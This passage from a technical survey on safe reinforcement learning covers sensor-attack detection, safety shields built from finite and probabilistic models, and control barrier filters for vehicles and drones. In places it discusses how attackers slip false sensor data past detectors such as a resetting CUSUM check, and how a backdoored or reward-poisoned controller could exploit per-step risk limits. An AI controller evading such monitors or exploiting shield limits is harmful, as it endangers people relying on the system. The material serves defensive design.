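Φ is the smallest shift that the attacker's modelling errors cause in any of the averages. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the alarm level is 0.14 and Φ must exceed 0.28, or 0.56 if the attacker is active only half the time. In effect, the controller needs a more accurate model of the system than the attacker has.

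The researchers tested this on a random walk with 11 positions, running 1,000 trials for each combination of training times. The amount of training the controller needed to detect the attack grew in proportion to the time the attacker had spent learning.

The guarantee covers only systems with finitely many states and sets no limit on how long detection may take. An earlier version, *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks* (Rani, 2023), extends the idea to linear systems with continuous states, but it also gives only a long-run guarantee. The test also needs a reward at every step, which many controllers no longer receive after training. It is therefore better suited to finding a long-running intrusion in a factory than to preventing a crash within the next second.

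### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can reveal a slow drift that is physically plausible. If the gap measured by radar drifts upwards by 0.4 m per step while the lidar measurement stays accurate, the two differ by 4 m after ten steps. The comparison has to allow for timing, because when the car is closing on an obstacle at 30 m/s, two correct readings taken 0.1 seconds apart differ by 3 m. If one sensor updates only five times a second, the comparison may also come up to 0.2 seconds late.

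If one sensor reports a gap of 40 m and another reports 60 m, at least one is wrong, but the two readings don't show which. A third reading of 60 m confirms that 60 m is correct only if at most one sensor can be wrong. If every sensor measures the gap directly, tolerating q wrong sensors requires 2q + 1 sensors, because the q + 1 correct readings then form a majority.

Al-Eryani proves a more general version for systems in which each sensor measures only part of the state. Without noise, a monitor can tolerate q false channels only if the remaining channels still determine the safety-relevant quantity after any 2q are removed. Otherwise, an attacker can make a safe and an unsafe situation produce identical readings, so no detector can tell them apart, however much computing power or training data it has.

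The monitor does not always need the full state. In Al-Eryani's example network, it could tolerate only one false channel if it had to reconstruct the full state, but three if it needed only the total load. With three trusted measurements, which the attacker could not influence, the number of false channels it could tolerate rose from two to six, because those measurements were enough by themselves. Such counts need a safety margin because an error of a fraction of a percent in the model changed the calculated number by a factor of three.

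The majority rule also depends on the sensors not failing together. Suppose a camera and a radar each give a badly wrong reading once in 1,000 steps. If these errors are independent, both sensors are wrong at the same step only once in a million steps. But if half of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as a faulty clock or power supply, both are wrong about once in 2,000 steps, or 500 times as often.

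Protection against an attacker depends more on how many separate attacks are needed to fool the sensors than on how many sensors there are. Two cameras that the same light pattern can fool should count as one source, because otherwise they will outvote a correct radar when both are fooled. The same applies to two distance estimates from one camera, or two neural networks trained on the same images. Han and Kim (2026), in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, found that an advanced anomaly detector and built-in failsafes were not enough to protect drones.

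### Distance from the training data

A reading can be correct and still lie outside anything the controller met in training. Out-of-distribution detectors look for such cases. One of the simplest calculates the Mahalanobis distance of an observation x from the training data:

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Here μ is the average training observation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training data. A gap of 10 m is normal in slow traffic and a speed of 30 m/s is normal on a motorway, but the combination is rare, so it receives a high score. Other detectors learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and give a high score when the prediction is wrong.

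*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten trained controllers for each task. The main comparison covered four faults: sensor noise, missing values, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. The separation score below is the probability that a detector scores a faulty step higher than a normal one at the same point in a run.

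| Detector | Separation score | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | Delay in steps | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI, the new method | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 µs |
| PEDM, several prediction networks | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 µs |
| One prediction network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 µs |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 µs |
| CUSUM on raw states | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 | 2.6 µs |

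ACTI uses one network to predict the next state and another to reconstruct the previous one, then checks whether the difference between their fits is normal for that point in the run. A version with only the forward prediction separated faulty from normal steps about equally well and raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it. Much of the accuracy came from averaging the score over 20 steps, which raised the separation score for medium-severity faults from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

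The poor result for CUSUM is weak evidence against the residual version described above, because the detector in this study added up deviations from the average state rather than from a physical prediction.

The delays in the table were measured at thresholds where each detector flagged about 5% of normal steps. In a car that runs the check ten times a second, that would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a single alarm is weak evidence. At 30 m/s, the car would travel 33 m during a delay of 11 steps, so the alarm may come too late to prevent a collision.

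A stricter threshold can make the delay much longer. In the lunar-lander benchmark, PEDM had the best average separation score of the eight detectors, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score it gave to any normal validation data, and many faulty steps scored below that.

No detector was best for every fault. A detector based on short-term patterns in the readings scored at least 0.998 on noise, missing values and shuffled readings. When a fault changed the lander's motion just during one action, the best detector scored only 0.636.

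Some detectors look good only because of how researchers test them. A detector's scores for each step often rise during a run even when nothing is wrong, so if researchers compare late faulty steps with early normal ones, a detector can do well just by tracking elapsed time. One detector in the lunar-lander benchmark achieved 0.901 in such a comparison, but only 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps at the same point in a run.

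None of these faults came from an attacker trying to avoid detection. Wu and colleagues describe a detector that flags unusual sequences of actions and note that it is less sensitive to infrequent or targeted attacks. It could miss attacks like the driving ones that changed about three observations per episode. It can also raise many false alarms in short tasks. Harmless novelty, such as a new road surface or an unusual lorry, may also trigger an alarm even though the controller handles it well.

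### What the checks should report

The checks can report one of three results for each quantity, such as the gap, because a pass or fail would discard information that the gate needs.

| Result | When it applies | What the gate receives |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | All checks pass and an independent sensor has just confirmed the reading | The reading with its normal error, such as 45 m ± 1 m |
| Suspect | Confirmation is missing or sensors disagree, but the error still has a known limit | A range, such as 37 to 53 m |
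| Unusable | The message is forged or too old, or nothing limits the error | No value |

The range in the second row follows from the CUSUM limit. If ten steps have passed without an alarm since the last independent confirmation, the hidden error can be up to 3 + 10 × 0.5 = 8 m. A reported gap of 45 m could then be as small as 37 m, less than the 40.4 m required at 20 m/s. This calculation leaves out errors in the confirming sensor and the motion model. Conformal prediction, which sets ranges from past errors, is one of the more rigorous alternatives.

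If two independent sensors report 40 m and 60 m and at least one is right, the checks should output both values. An average of 50 m would be wrong in either case. Al-Eryani recommends this approach when the readings fit several states. A monitor that evaluates all of these states cannot miss the dangerous one, but an attacker may be able to trigger unnecessary interventions.

A reading should not be trusted solely because it raised no alarm. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole using a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. It tuned a CUSUM detector to a false positive rate below 5%, but its calculations still assumed the detector would miss 30% of attacks.

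The state estimate also needs to be corrected after an alarm. If the detector takes seven steps to catch a drift of 1 m per step, the estimated gap may already be wrong by up to 7 m. An estimator that then ignores the radar and relies on prediction starts from that wrong gap. It should instead predict forward from the last confirmed estimate, with a range of possible gaps that widens over time. If the prediction assumes that the car ahead holds its speed but that car brakes at 8 m/s², the error reaches 4 m after one second and 16 m after two.

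Murguia and Ruths' version of CUSUM resets its sum to zero after an alarm. The program therefore has to store the alarm separately. Otherwise, the reading will look normal again at the next step, and the attacker can keep falsifying it until the sum reaches the threshold again. The program should mark the reading as trusted again only after an independent sensor has agreed with it for some time.

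## Building a shield from a finite model

Once the input checks have produced a state estimate, the gate has to determine which actions are acceptable in that state. A shield looks them up in a table that lists the allowed actions for every state of a finite model. Engineers compute this table before the system runs, using only the model and the safety rule. Most of these calculations assume that the shield receives the true state.

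### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the controller the list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the controller has chosen, passes it on if it is on the list, and replaces it if not.

Suppose a car's controller gives accelerating a score of 0.9, holding speed 0.7 and braking hard 0.2, and the shield allows only holding speed and braking hard. With a pre-shield, the controller will hold its speed, because that is the allowed action with the highest score. A post-shield that can read the scores can make the same choice. A post-shield that always substitutes hard braking also satisfies the rule, but it slows the car unnecessarily and may surprise the driver behind.

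A pre-shield needs a controller that accepts a list of allowed actions and keeps to it. Könighofer and colleagues note that common learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept such a list. A post-shield works with any controller, although overwriting actions can interfere with learning. If an attacker may have altered the controller's software, a post-shield is the better choice, because every command has to pass through it before reaching the brakes or engine.

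### Working backwards from a crash

In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues explain the calculation with their delivery drone on its grid of buildings. The wind blows from the southwest, so a drone that flies north may end up one cell to the north or northeast, and one that flies east may end up one cell to the east or northeast.

A shield that has to rule out every crash ignores how likely each outcome is. It treats the flight as a game between two players, in which the drone picks a direction and then the environment picks the outcome. The algorithm for solving this "safety game" has three steps:

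1. Mark every cell that contains a building as unsafe.
2. Mark a cell as dangerous if, whatever the drone does there, the environment can send it to a marked cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new cells.

Suppose columns 1 to 6 run from west to east and rows A to F from south to north. A building fills cells 5A to 5D, the cells north of it are free, and the drone can fly only north or east.

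| Round | New dangerous cells | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | From 4C, either direction can end in 5D |
| 2 | 3A, 3B | From 3B, either direction can end in 4C |
| 3 | 2A | From 2A, either direction can end in 3B |
| 4 | None | From 1A, flying north ends in 1B or 2B, which are both unmarked |

The unmarked cells are the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in this set. In 1A, the drone may fly north but not east, because flying east could take it to 2A. From there, three gusts in a row would carry it through 3B and 4C into the building.

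Every unmarked cell has at least one action that keeps the drone among the unmarked cells, since otherwise the algorithm would have marked it. A drone that starts in an unmarked cell therefore always has an allowed action and never crashes, as long as the model includes every possible outcome. The computing time grows linearly with the size of the model.

Giving the drone more actions can shrink the dangerous region but never enlarge it. If the drone could hover in place in any wind, none of the six cells would be dangerous, but it would never deliver its package if it only hovered.

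The same method handles rules that span several time steps if the state includes some memory. For the rule "whenever the gap is unsafe, brake within 0.5 s", each state of the car must also include the monitor's counter, which makes the model up to seven times larger. The unsafe states are those in which the counter has reached 6.

Treating the environment as an opponent is useful when there is too little data to estimate probabilities, or when another party may be hostile. In one of the article's simulations, the shield was designed as if a second drone were trying to collide with the first, so the guarantee held however the second drone behaved.

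### Allowing a small risk

Ruling out every crash can be too strict. Suppose the wind has a 5% chance of diverting the drone at each step. A drone that keeps flying north from 2A crashes only if the wind diverts it three times in a row, a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The safety game still puts 2A in the same category as 4A, where even the best choice of directions leads to a crash about 14% of the time. In other models, such as one where an engine can fail at any moment, no action is free of risk, so the safe set is empty.

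A probabilistic shield allows an action if the risk after it is low enough. Let pₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of failure within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise, the shield's designer calculates

riskₕ(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · pₕ₋₁(s′)

pₕ(s) = minₐ riskₕ(s, a)

starting from p₀, which is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. The shield allows action a in state s if riskₕ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is the risk limit. In other words, it asks how likely a failure would be if the system took this action now and the safest available actions afterwards.

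For the drone with a 5% chance of a gust, the results are:

| Cell | Risk of flying north | Allowed at λ = 0? | At λ = 3%? | At λ = 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 14.3% | No | No | No |
| 4B | 9.75% | No | No | No |
| 4C | 5% | No | No | Yes |
| 3A | 0.73% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3B | 0.25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2A | 0.01% | No | Yes | Yes |

The limit also determines how closely the drone may approach the building. Flying east from 3C carries a 4.75% risk, so a shield with a 5% limit allows it but one with a 3% limit does not.

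The horizon h has to be finite in many applications because even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if it recurs forever. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 per step has a 0.2% chance of occurring within 20 steps, but a 99.995% chance within 100,000 steps, which take less than three hours at ten steps a second. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

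The package-delivery simulation described earlier used a horizon of 20 steps and limits of 0, 3% and 5%. There were fewer crashes during training with stricter limits.

### How permitted risks add up

Limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the risk of the whole run to the same value. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a four-step system. At each step, action A is harmless and action B causes a failure with probability 0.1. The designer wants the probability of failure over all four steps to be at most 0.1.

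At the first step, the shield allows B because the controller could choose A from then on, which would keep the total risk at 0.1. At the second step, the same reasoning applies again, since the first risk is now in the past. A controller can therefore choose B every time, and its probability of failure is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344

or more than three times the intended limit.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). If a shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

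1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

for any controller. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The shield knows the true state.
- The model's transition probabilities are correct.
- The system starts in a state with at least one allowed action.
- The system never reaches a state that is still safe but has no allowed action.

In outline, the proof starts from the fact that an allowed action causes an immediate failure with probability at most λ, because the risk calculation includes the next step. If no failure occurs, the fourth assumption ensures that the new state also has an allowed action. The system therefore stays in such a state with probability at least 1 − λ at each step, and with probability at least (1 − λ)ⁿ over n steps.

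The four-step example reaches the bound exactly, so no better bound holds for all systems. Looking further ahead does not improve the bound either, because the shield in the example already looks ahead to the end of the run and still allows B each time.

For the drone's shields, the bound over 20 steps is 46% with a 3% limit and 64% with a 5% limit. The simulated drones lost reward when they crashed, which gave them an incentive not to take the maximum permitted risk at every step. A controller with a backdoor or a poisoned reward may lack that incentive. A designer worried about these attacks should choose λ from the bound rather than from the performance of well-behaved controllers. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, keeping the bound below 1% for an hour requires a λ of about one in 3.6 million.

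The fourth assumption is strong. Suppose a narrow passage ends at a wall 30 steps away, the drone cannot turn around inside, and the shield looks 20 steps ahead. The shield detects no danger at the entrance and lets the drone in. Ten steps later, a crash within 20 steps is certain and the shield has no action left to allow. Scarbro and colleagues give an example in which a shielded controller is almost certain to reach such a state. These states need a separate emergency response, but engineers can find many of them before deployment by checking which states the shielded system can reach.

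Some earlier shields compare each action with the safest one available, so that at least one action is always allowed. A typical version allows an action if its risk is at most twice that of the safest action. If the safest action has a 1% risk, the limit is 2%. If the safest action has a 60% risk, the shield allows everything, since no risk can exceed 100%. If a risk-free action exists, the shield forbids all risky ones, however small the risk. These shields provide no guarantee for the whole run.

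### Why a shield cannot be both safe and fully permissive

Ideally, a shield would be both safe and maximally permissive. A safe shield keeps the probability of failure over the whole run within a chosen limit, whatever the controller does. A maximally permissive shield never interferes with a controller that already meets this limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can guarantee both properties if the limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

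The proof uses a system with two branches and a limit of 50%. The system goes left or right with equal probability. On each side, the controller can choose a cautious action that never fails or a reckless action that always fails.

| Controller | On the left | On the right | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reckless | Cautious | 50% |
| 2 | Cautious | Reckless | 50% |
| 3 | Reckless | Reckless | 100% |

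Suppose the system goes left and the controller proposes the reckless action. A maximally permissive shield has to allow it, because the proposal might come from controller 1, which meets the limit. Likewise, it has to allow the reckless action on the right, because the proposal might come from controller 2. But then the shield also lets controller 3 take the reckless action on both sides, and controller 3 always fails, so the shield is not safe.

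The same argument works for other limits. If the limit is 10%, for example, let 80% of runs end safely before they reach the two branches. Each reckless action then adds 10 percentage points to the total probability of failure, so the limit allows one but not both.

The limit applies to all possible runs together, but the shield observes only the current one. The shield could overcome this if it had the controller's choices on every other branch, but computing those would amount to verifying the whole controller, which shields are meant to avoid. If the limit is zero, no branch may carry any risk, so the shield can check each one separately. The shield from the safety game is therefore both safe and maximally permissive for its own rule.

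### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose three kinds of shield, each of which achieves only part of the ideal. The shields differ in how they account for the branches the system did not enter.

An optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have taken the safest actions everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the controller has taken:

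Σₖ Pr(k) · [risk(sₖ, aₖ) − p(sₖ)]

Here Pr(k) is the probability of reaching step k along the path the system took, and the bracket is the chosen action's risk minus the safest action's risk. The shield allows an action if the total stays within the limit for the run minus p(s₀), the risk that is unavoidable from the start. Once this allowance is used up, the shield allows only the safest actions.

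This solves the problem in the four-step example for a controller that does not choose at random. The first use of B adds 0.1 to the total, which reaches the limit. A second use at the next step would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. But the optimistic shield fails in the two-branch example. The reckless actions on the left and right each add 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the limit.

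A pessimistic shield assumes the controller would have taken the most dangerous actions everywhere else. It adds up how much the controller's cautious choices have reduced the worst possible risk, and allows a risky action only after this total is large enough. In the four-step example, the worst possible risk starts at 34.4%. After three uses of A, B can be used at most once, so the worst possible risk has fallen to 10% and the shield allows B at the fourth step. In the two-branch example, the shield blocks both reckless actions.

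A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any more controllers without becoming unsafe. In the two-branch example, it could allow the reckless action on the left and block it on the right, or the other way round. It could also allow the reckless action on each branch with a probability of up to one half. These shields allow different controllers, so the designer has to choose between them.

| Shield | Keeps the whole run within the limit? | Four steps, 10% limit | Two branches, 50% limit |
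|---|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | Yes | Never allows B | Blocks both reckless actions |
| Same limit for each decision | No | Allows B every time | Blocks both |
| Optimistic | No | Allows B once | Allows both |
| Pessimistic | Yes | Allows B only at the last step | Blocks both |
| Saturated | Yes | Depends on the choice made | Allows one, or a mixture |

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists but do not give an algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, their program approaches one step by step. It starts with a strict shield and goes through a log of situations and proposed actions, allowing each action if the worst controller that the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit. The order matters, because allowing an unimportant action early can use up allowable risk that a more useful action would have needed.

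The program can also learn while the system is running. It blocks a new action the first time, then decides after the episode whether to allow it in future. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe, even if each version were safe on its own. In the two-branch example, the shield would immediately allow the reckless action on whichever branch the system had taken, so a controller that is reckless on both branches would always fail.

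### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone deliveries. The table below gives the results for controllers that maximised reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 20% on the probability of failure. Each cell shows the probability of failure followed by the share of the controller's actions that the shield allowed. The "relative" shield uses the difference between each action's risk and that of the safest action.

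| Task | No shield | No risk allowed | Relative shield | Learned while running | Learned from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 15 states | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% | 12.5%, 73.5% | 12.5%, 93.6% | 12.5%, 96.8% |
| Power management, 797 states | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87.0% | 9.7%, 90.8% |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 53.8% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Drone, about 87,000 states | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 19.7%, 73.3% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

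Both learned shields met the limit on every task and allowed far more actions than the shield that accepted no risk. The relative shield broke the limit on two tasks because it did not intervene. On the larger drone task, however, it allowed more actions than the learned shields and had a lower probability of failure, even though it has no guarantee.

Banning all risk can block actions unnecessarily. In the corridor, the unshielded controller already met the 20% limit, yet the strict shield let through only 2% of the controller's actions. The pessimistic shield was also too strict to be useful in these tests, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the relative one.

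Tracking the past was often necessary. On the smaller drone task, a version that used only the current state allowed 23.9% of actions, while the version that used the whole history allowed 65.6%. On the power-management task, the simpler version did slightly better, because what it learned about a state applied regardless of how the system had reached it.

Most of the shields learned from logs came close to their final performance after 40,000 additions. They used less than 500 MB of memory, and even the slowest answered about 700 queries a second in a simulator. This is fast enough for a car that makes ten decisions a second, but the largest model had only 87,000 states.

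### Shields for uncertain probabilities

The calculations so far use exact transition probabilities, which engineers rarely know. They can estimate these probabilities by recording how often each outcome occurs, but a small sample can be misleading. If the true probability of a gust is 5% per flight, a sample of 20 flights has a 36% chance of containing no gusts. A shield using the observed frequency would then assign gusts a probability of zero and let the drone fly right beside the building.

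Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with an interval. The result is a robust MDP, in which an imaginary adversary picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals permit. The intervals come from the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard statistical technique. If an outcome has not occurred in N trials, the upper end of its interval is

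1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

where τ is the accepted probability that the interval is wrong. With τ = 0.05, the upper limit for the gust is 17% after 20 trials without one, 3.6% after 100 and 0.37% after 1,000.

For a guarantee to cover the whole model, all the model's intervals have to be right at once. With 1,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, τ has to be 0.00005 for each transition. This raises the upper limit after 100 trials from 3.6% to 10%.

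The shield also keeps a budget for the remaining probability of failure. At each step, the controller chooses an action and divides the budget among the possible next states. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these new budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities in the intervals, is no higher than the current budget. A failed state has a budget of 1, and every other state must receive at least its unavoidable risk.

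In the four-step example, a controller with a budget of 0.1 can choose B if it leaves none of the budget for later steps, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If the data only narrow B's failure rate to between 8% and 12%, the shield has to use 12%, which exceeds the budget, so it blocks B.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for a finite model and an exact risk calculation, every controller that this shield accepts is safe and every safe controller can pass. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because the controller here gives the shield additional information. In the two-branch example, it must specify in advance whether it assigns the 50% risk budget to the left branch, the right branch or partly to each. The shield rejects a controller that is reckless on both branches, however it divides the budget.

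The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a game based on Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could construct them. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often fell short with small and medium samples, although they sometimes earned more reward. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields became less cautious and their reward approached that of a shield using the true probabilities.

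The reported safety rates came from 15 test episodes for each configuration, averaged over three training runs, so they could not have revealed rare failures. The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the proof, which requires samples from the system that the shield will protect. If engineers collect the samples in a simulator whose brakes are stronger than the real ones, the intervals will shrink around the wrong values.

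Data alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible, so the method needs either a list of all possible transitions or an assumed minimum probability for any transition that can occur. An event rarer than this minimum, such as a bird strike, could be missing from the model even after 20,000 samples.

### Software and the size of the model

TEMPEST, a program built on the model checker Storm, computes shields for models that contain chance, opponents or both. Until recently, its users had to read its output into their own training software by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduces TempestPy, a Python library that removes this step. The user provides three things:

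- a model written in the PRISM language, a standard format for probabilistic models;
- a question such as "What is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps?";
- a risk limit, such as 5%.

The library computes the risk of every action in every state once and stores the results, so the user can try another risk limit without repeating the calculation. If no action meets the limit, its pre-shield offers the least risky one, and the 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ bound no longer applies from then on.

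The user also has to write a function that converts each observation into a state of the model, and a mistake in it can make a correct shield useless. For example, if the function rounds a gap of 40.6 m up to 41 m, the shield will look up the wrong row of its table. Rounding distances down avoids this error. The software's own grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, don't need this function because each model matches its world by construction.

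In one of these worlds, the learner had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping on each tile. With a shield set to a risk limit of 1% or 0.1%, the learner earned high reward early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded learner eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another world, an opponent tried to catch the learner. With a risk limit of zero, the learner soon reached its goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded learner never learned to escape. The results are averages over five training runs.

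The main obstacle to using this software on a real vehicle is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a model gains variables or uses finer steps. Suppose a model of the motorway records the gap in 200 steps of 1 m and each car's speed in 40 steps of 1 m/s. It has 200 × 40 × 40 = 320,000 states. Adding a third vehicle, with its own gap and speed, multiplies this by 8,000 to give 2.56 billion. Halving the step size for all five quantities then raises the total to about 82 billion.

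Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more. TempestPy works with smaller models because it stores every state individually.

Designers can reduce the number of states by leaving out variables that do not affect safety. A drone's shield can omit the temperature and the destination, for example, even if the controller uses them. Designers can also have the system calculate risks as it runs, only for states it could reach soon. This saves memory, but the computer must finish the calculation before the next decision is due.

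### Model errors and explanations

A shield can fail if its model leaves out something important or contains wrong numbers. Robust shields help with wrong numbers, but they cannot account for something missing from the model, such as a second drone. Small errors can also add up. If each step's probabilities are off by 0.001 in total variation distance, the calculated risk over 20 steps can be off by as much as 0.02. An action with a calculated risk of 3% could then have a true risk of nearly 5%.

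Engineers could look for such errors by inspecting the shield's decisions, but a table with thousands of rows is hard to interpret. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, summarise it with decision trees, which reach a conclusion through a series of simple comparisons. Their method sorts all states into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Drone example with a 5% limit |
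|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the risk limit | 3D |
| Critical | Some actions are within the limit | 4C, where the drone may fly only north |
| Dangerous | No action is within the limit | 4A and 4B |
| Unsafe | The system has already broken the rule | 5A to 5D |

A user can ask for up to three levels of explanation. In an example from Rieder and colleagues, a vehicle is 4 m from an obstacle and the shield does not let it hold its speed. The first tree shows that the situation is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. The second shows that only braking is acceptable below 5 m. The third shows that holding speed would bring the vehicle 2 m closer, and that even braking from there would lead to a collision within two steps.

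A single tree for an entire shield would often be too large to read, so the method explains only the current situation in detail. In the experiments, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields.

These explanations come from the same model as the shield, so a convincing explanation does not prove that the decision was right. But they can make a wrong model easier to spot. If the first tree labels a car as safe when it is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary queue 60 m away, an engineer who knows the car needs 75 m to stop can see that something is wrong.

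## Filtering continuous steering, braking and thrust commands

A shield's table works well when the controller chooses among a few actions, such as flying north or east, but a car's engine and brakes can produce any acceleration within a range. If the motorway model with 320,000 states listed every acceleration from −6 to +3 m/s² in steps of 0.1, its table would need 29 million entries. Adding 100 steering angles would raise this to 2.9 billion, and the table would still not cover accelerations and angles between the listed values. In their 2022 survey, Könighofer and colleagues write that finding the most permissive enforcer for a continuous system is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it in every case.

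A safety filter calculates an acceptable command as the system runs. To do this, it either describes the safe set with a function of the state or searches for a safe plan. The main methods are control barrier functions, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and predictive filters. Their basic versions assume that the filter knows the true state.

### A barrier for the following distance

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied the idea to adaptive cruise control. They started from the driving rule that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. With speed in m/s, this gives

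h = gap − 1.8 × speed

The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −κh

The decay rate κ sets how quickly the car may use up its remaining margin. If the inequality always holds, h is at least h(0)e^(−κt) after t seconds, so it cannot become negative if it starts positive. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) uses the same barrier and linear limit.

Suppose the gap is 40 m, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the car ahead at 15 m/s, and κ is 0.5 per second. The controller proposes an acceleration of +1 m/s².

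- The barrier is h = 40 − 1.8 × 20 = 4 m, so it may fall by at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s.
- The gap is shrinking by 5 m/s, and an acceleration a changes the required distance by 1.8a per second, so dh/dt = −5 − 1.8a.
- The condition −5 − 1.8a ≥ −2 means that a must be at most −1.67 m/s².

The filter therefore changes the commanded acceleration from +1 to −1.67 m/s², the closest value that satisfies the condition. After 0.1 s, h is 3.81 m.

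For several commands at once, the filter solves a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −κh(x) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

Here u_des is the controller's proposed command, f describes how the system moves without any command, and g describes the effect of the commands. The left side of the first constraint is dh/dt, which is linear in u, so a computer can solve the problem quickly.

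The decay rate determines how early the filter intervenes. For the same two cars:

| Decay rate κ, per second | Highest acceleration allowed | Result for a proposed +1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.78 m/s² | −2.78 |
| 0.1 | −2.56 m/s² | −2.56 |
| 0.5 | −1.67 m/s² | −1.67 |
| 1 | −0.56 m/s² | −0.56 |
| 2 | +1.67 m/s² | Unchanged |

With κ = 0, h may never fall, so the car would have to brake at 2.78 m/s² even if the car ahead were 200 m away. Ames and colleagues criticise earlier barrier conditions for this kind of restriction. A high κ lets the car approach the edge of the safe set quickly. If it is still 5 m/s faster than the car ahead when it gets there, it must brake at 2.78 m/s² whatever the value of κ.

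### When the brakes cannot deliver

If ice limits braking to 1 m/s², no available command satisfies the condition in the example. Even at full braking, h falls at 3.2 m/s, faster than the permitted 2 m/s. The car breaks the distance rule after 1.7 seconds and is too close for three seconds, by up to 1.1 m. It does not crash, because the gap never falls below 27 m.

If the car approaches a stationary queue at the same gap and speed, the condition requires it to brake at 10 m/s². A car that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the queue at about 9 m/s. The barrier is at fault because h was positive in a state from which the car could not stop in time. A function is a valid control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the condition.

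The first cruise controller that Ames and colleagues built kept its distance in simulation but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then built a second barrier that accounts for the permitted braking force. For a stationary obstacle, this barrier is h = gap − v²/(2b), where v is the vehicle's speed and b is the guaranteed braking deceleration. At 20 m/s with b = 4 m/s², h reaches zero at a gap of 50 m, so the filter starts braking before that point.

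Their barrier for steering works in the same way. A car may drift at most 0.9 m from the centre of its lane, and the barrier subtracts from this limit the distance needed to stop the drift. If the car is drifting outwards at 0.6 m/s and can correct this at 1 m/s², it needs 0.18 m to stop drifting. It must therefore start steering back before it is 0.72 m off centre.

Some safety rules need an extra step because the command affects them only indirectly. For h = gap − 5, dh/dt depends on the two speeds but not on the acceleration. A higher-order barrier defines ψ = dh/dt + k₁h and requires dψ/dt ≥ −k₂ψ, where dψ/dt depends on the acceleration. Both h and ψ must be non-negative at the start.

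### Dividing a correction among several actuators

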